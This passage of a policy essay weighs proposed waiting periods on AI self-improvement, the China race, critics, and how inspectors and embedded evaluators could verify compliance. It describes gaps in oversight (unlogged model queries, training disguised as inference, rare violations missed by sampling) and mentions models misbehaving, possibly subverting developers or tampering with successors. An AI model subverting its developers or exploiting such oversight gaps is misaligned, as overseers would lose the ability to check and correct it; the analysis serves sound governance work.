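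Anthropic's lobbying provides better evidence of industry influence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think-tank, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models, except where catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. His position would be more convincing if Anthropic supported a bill that included both.

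Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted an earlier call by Anthropic to make a coordinated slowdown possible, telling Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Since then, Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks, a real disadvantage in a close race. But one short delay does not show that the company would accept a binding law, or keep waiting if its competitors went ahead.

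### China

President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. In September he described AI as a race, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Amodei also worries that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first, and gives this as a reason not to stop altogether.

The wait could use up a significant part of the American lead. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a US company takes 120 days to build each generation, then waits 60 days without making progress. Three generations would take 540 days instead of 360, a delay of about six months, enough to erase the lead if it is six months. If older models kept working during the waits at half the new model's speed, the delay would be about three months. With 90-day waits, these delays would be about nine months and four and a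 half months.

Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead over China by making it harder for China to progress. According to InfoCom, he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and protect companies' weights and algorithms from theft. This would let American companies wait longer if the controls worked and Chinese developers did not find other ways to make progress. Sanders, Casar and Khanna all want the government to seek international agreements as well. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement.

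### Doubts about the danger

Other critics, such as Nathan Lambert, doubt that recursive self-improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion. On this view, a law against a runaway process might burden companies with preventing something that was not going to happen.

The evidence about AI's research ability is mixed. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas for an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who worked for a similar time, five to seven days. But the project covered only one problem and two people, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not produce acceptable research.

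A waiting period does not require settling this dispute first. If Lambert is right, new models will add little to the pace of research, *s* will stay close to 1, and companies will lose little by waiting, though they would still have to pay for records and inspections. A ban or a long pause is harder to defend on such uncertain evidence, because it sacrifices a great deal even if the danger never arrives. Casar emphasised medical breakthroughs when he explained why his bill would not pause all AI, but even a pause on only the most advanced systems could delay some of them.

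### Critics who want a full stop

For the mathematician Olle Häggström, 14 days is so short that he can hardly find words for it. He imagines that it takes six more generations for AI to become so capable that Anthropic could no longer stop it. Even if research halted completely during every wait, the trial would gain

6 × 14 = 84 days

He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver should stop the car, because slowing down a little is not enough when nobody knows where the edge is.

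By the same calculation, six waits of 60 to 90 days under Amodei's proposed law would gain roughly 12 to 18 months. Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if people spent it on alignment. So by his own standard, the law might gain enough time, though the trial would not. But the totals for both the law and the trial assume that no research happens during the waits. If research continued at half speed with older models, the law would gain only six to nine months.

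Häggström also objects to Anthropic's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. This follows if the company's waiting would delay the destruction. If a less careful competitor would take the lead within months, waiting might achieve little, although it could still persuade others that the danger was serious.

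Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, says that the proposed waiting periods are too short and would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. He adds that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is largely right about the waiting period. A company that takes 120 days per generation produces about three generations a year. Under a 60-day wait, it could produce about six if its new models became fast enough to do the remaining work in a day. To prevent that, the agency would have to lengthen the wait as companies built models faster, which Amodei's plan would allow.

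Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, make a deeper objection. They argue that regulating models case by case will fail because scientists do not know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Companies might then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for the parts of the plan that rely on testing, but less so for the wait itself, which delays every significantly better model whether or not it passes a test. But if the tests are still poor when the wait ends, the company may start using a dangerous model 60 days later than it otherwise would have, with no better idea of what the model can do.

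## Whether a limit could be verified and would hold under competition

A waiting period helps only if the company waits. Suppose a company promises not to use its new model for capabilities research for 14 days, but on day 3 an engineer asks the model how to speed up the next training run and uses its answer. Nobody outside the company would notice. An inspector who could read the company's logs might find the conversation, unless the engineer had used a system that kept no logs.

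Competition makes this more serious, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has less reason to keep its own promise.

### What each route leaves behind

A company would find it hard to hide the training of a frontier model. Training uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a town. An inspector can count the chips and read the electricity meter. But the same data centre may also serve customers, so she can't tell from the meter alone what the chips are doing.

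To check that a released model has not changed, she can use a fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find other weights that produce the same code. She also has to confirm that customers are getting replies from that model, perhaps by sending the same requests to her own copy and comparing the replies. Identical weights can give slightly different replies, because the way chips group requests affects how they round numbers, so she would have to allow for small differences or require software that makes the arithmetic repeatable.

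Job records can show which model worked on which project. The company writes these records, so the inspector should compare them with the total time the company's chips were running. If a company runs 100,000 chips constantly and its records account for 96 per cent of that time, the missing 4 per cent is equivalent to 4,000 chips running constantly. The gap might be a bookkeeping error or a large secret research project.

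| Route | What an inspector could check | What she could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and notes | Stored files, if the operator keeps old versions | A manual that someone pastes into one conversation and then deletes |
| Tools and scaffold | Software versions and permissions | A small change to a prompt that has a large effect |
| More computing time | Chip use and bills | One long hacking job among millions of ordinary requests |
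| Weight changes in use | Fingerprints of the weights | What the new weights enable the system to do |
| Retraining and successors | Chips, electricity and job records | Small experiments, and advice a model gives in conversation |
| New ideas | Papers, staff interviews and the logs of research agents | Most of what researchers think and tell each other |

Cheap improvements can matter a great deal. The search that more than doubled the Darwin Gödel Machine's score cost about $22,000 and trained no model, so an inspector watching for large training runs would have missed it.

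### Training that looks like ordinary use

Inspectors would also find it increasingly hard to tell training from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a practice task before the training program adjusts its weights. These attempts are inference, and they can take up most of the chips' time.

As a rough rule, a model needs 2 arithmetic operations per weight to write a token, and the training program needs 6 to learn from it. But chips write slowly, because each token depends on the one before. Suppose they run at 5 per cent of full speed when writing and 40 per cent when adjusting weights. The share of their time spent on writing is then

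(2 / 0.05) / (2 / 0.05 + 6 / 0.40) = 40 / 55 ≈ 73%

The chips that generate the attempts can also be in a different data centre from the ones that adjust the weights, and they may look to an inspector like chips serving customers. At Cursor, the chips generating the attempts were in fact serving customers, because the company trained its coding model on conversations with users.

A law that counts training operations must therefore specify whether to include the attempts. If a developer makes four attempts for each one it learns from, the attempts take 8 operations per weight for every 6 spent on learning, so excluding them would leave out more than half of the operations. The fingerprint would still show when new weights replaced old ones in a released model, but not whether a company was saving good answers to train a successor later.

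### Checking without trust

Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how countries could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It proposes six layers of verification. One is built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people.

A chip could sign a record of the programs it ran, and devices on the network cables could record the data passing between groups of chips. An inspector could then repeat a random sample of the recorded work on a computer she trusts and check whether the results match what the company declared. Electricity sensors might reveal chips doing undeclared work, and a whistleblower programme would let staff report whatever the equipment missed.

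Random checks are good at catching large violations. Suppose a company divides its declared work into 10,000 pieces and the inspector repeats 100 of them. If 5 per cent of the pieces are false, the chance that she finds at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If only ten pieces are false, her chance falls to about 10 per cent. She would probably catch a company secretly training a large model but miss one running a few forbidden experiments.

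Baker and colleagues think countries could eventually verify compliance in this way, although much of the technology still has to be built or tested against people trying to defeat it. Several layers help because a country that learned to fake its chips' reports would still have to get past the other devices and keep its own staff quiet. But the framework is for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so it would do little to reveal what the accountancy firm's agent had written in its notes.

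In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted a treaty meant to cover small research projects as well. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on training large models across scattered computers. The institute believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but warned that new methods could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist.

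Restricting research would cover advances that counting chips misses, but governments would have to monitor what scientists study, and they could never be sure that a researcher with a whiteboard was obeying. Automating research may make verification slightly easier. AI agents run on chips and usually produce text that a company can store, so their ideas leave more evidence than a person's do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

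Someone independent has to read those records. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could already have tampered with its successor or be running without permission inside the company. Apollo does this kind of evaluation itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But Anthropic was already using unreleased models to help with its research, so the concern is real.

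The alternative is to embed evaluators in a company, with much the same access as its staff. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make this credible: evaluators should be independent, and companies should use several organisations with different expertise. It also calls for evaluators to be free to publish their findings and evidence, to be protected from retaliation, and to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

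In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is too sensitive to publish, so evaluators should examine it and share their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

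| | The letter's condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff who assess risks, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Roughly the same as the company's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Some internal resources, agreed for each project; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
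| Publication | Findings and evidence, with only narrow and time-limited redactions | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticise publicly | Varies: Apollo may publish two reports, but Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Range of evaluators | Several organisations | METR has the fullest access; the biosecurity group SecureBio has less | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |

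METR is not allowed to see model architecture, so if a new model proposed a better design for its successor, the best evidence might be in documents METR cannot open. METR could still search the job records for the model's name.

At OpenAI, METR's first project covers misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. Apollo has six people there for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which an inspector of a waiting period would have to do. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI consider the terms a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. They may have a grievance, but the restrictions on access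 support their complaint.

The small number of auditors is also a problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compares METR's six-person team with the much larger groups of examiners who work inside big banks, and expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Six people could probably check one narrow promise, such as a 14-day wait, but they could not also review everything else the company does.

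Money could compromise evaluators too. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it accepts free use of companies' models. The companies also choose their evaluators and might not invite a critical one back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, because no uniform rules protect the evaluators.

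### What evaluators can establish

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that evaluators can verify much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says that companies do not make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support.

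Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to publicly confirm or disprove. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use, which evaluators can test by searching the records for counterexamples. Another is that anyone monitoring a model could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. This is much harder to establish because it also covers reasoning that nobody has seen yet.

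Cotra's objection is weaker against a waiting period, because evaluators can check what a company did with a model without knowing how dangerous the model is.

A limit on the pace of progress would be much harder to check, even with good access. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figures ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the tests. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. A company accused of breaking a limit of 1.5 could choose an analysis that put it below the limit.

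Secrecy also makes outside checking harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and says that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they hide. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish explained in the post that ETV Bharat reproduced that this review was separate from the embedded arrangement. The new terms may therefore allow METR to publish more. A government inspector bound by confidentiality, like a bank examiner, could read the withheld evidence without publishing it and would not need the company's invitation.

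### Carlsmith on competition

A company that could prove it was waiting might still not want to wait for long. Carlsmith argued in 2021 that safety strategies based on limited capability tend to become obsolete as frontier systems improve. A developer may keep its system safe by keeping it weak, but other developers will build stronger ones, and customers will want them. The developer then has to relax the limit or fall behind.

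As a way out, he suggests using limited systems to find safety methods that also work on more capable ones. The limit would then have to last only until the research succeeded. If people alone would need 24 months to find such a method, and limited models made the work three times as fast, the research would take eight months. A company with a six-month lead could not finish before its nearest rival caught up, unless the rival waited too. The company would also have to trust the method on systems more capable than any it had tested the method on.

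Verification can make it easier for rivals to wait together. Suppose cheating on a shared waiting period is worth *G* to a company that gets away with it, and a company that is caught loses this gain and pays a penalty *P*. If the chance of being caught is *q*, cheating does not pay on average when

*q* × *P* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion by secretly breaking a limit on AI self-improvement, and would lose that gain if caught. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion to deter the company. If they catch four in five, it has to be only more than $250 million. A voluntary promise carries no fine, though a company caught breaking one would lose some trust.

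### The delays of 2026

Companies did slow down in 2026, which is evidence against the simplest form of the competitive argument, that competition prevents any company from slowing down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks. Anthropic later postponed training its next model for at least six weeks and, according to The Straits Times, also delayed full internal use of a frontier model.

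Supporters of pacing can point out that Anthropic delayed the training although no law required it to. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the decision, and that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He also argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day he announced these steps, so investors evidently did not panic, though the rise may have had other causes.

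Critics such as Häggström point to the length of the delays. Anthropic's own delay is also much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times sees this as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Fixing security flaws is useful, but it isn't the kind of progress Carlsmith's way out requires, because securing computers does not improve the next model's objectives.

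Both readings fit the evidence so far. Anthropic could delay training by six weeks and still expect to be ahead, since that is roughly a quarter of a six-month lead. The pauses that followed incidents show that companies will stop when something has visibly gone wrong, which is less demanding than stopping because something might go wrong. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. Extending it while a rival released a better model would be much stronger evidence that a voluntary limit can hold under competition.
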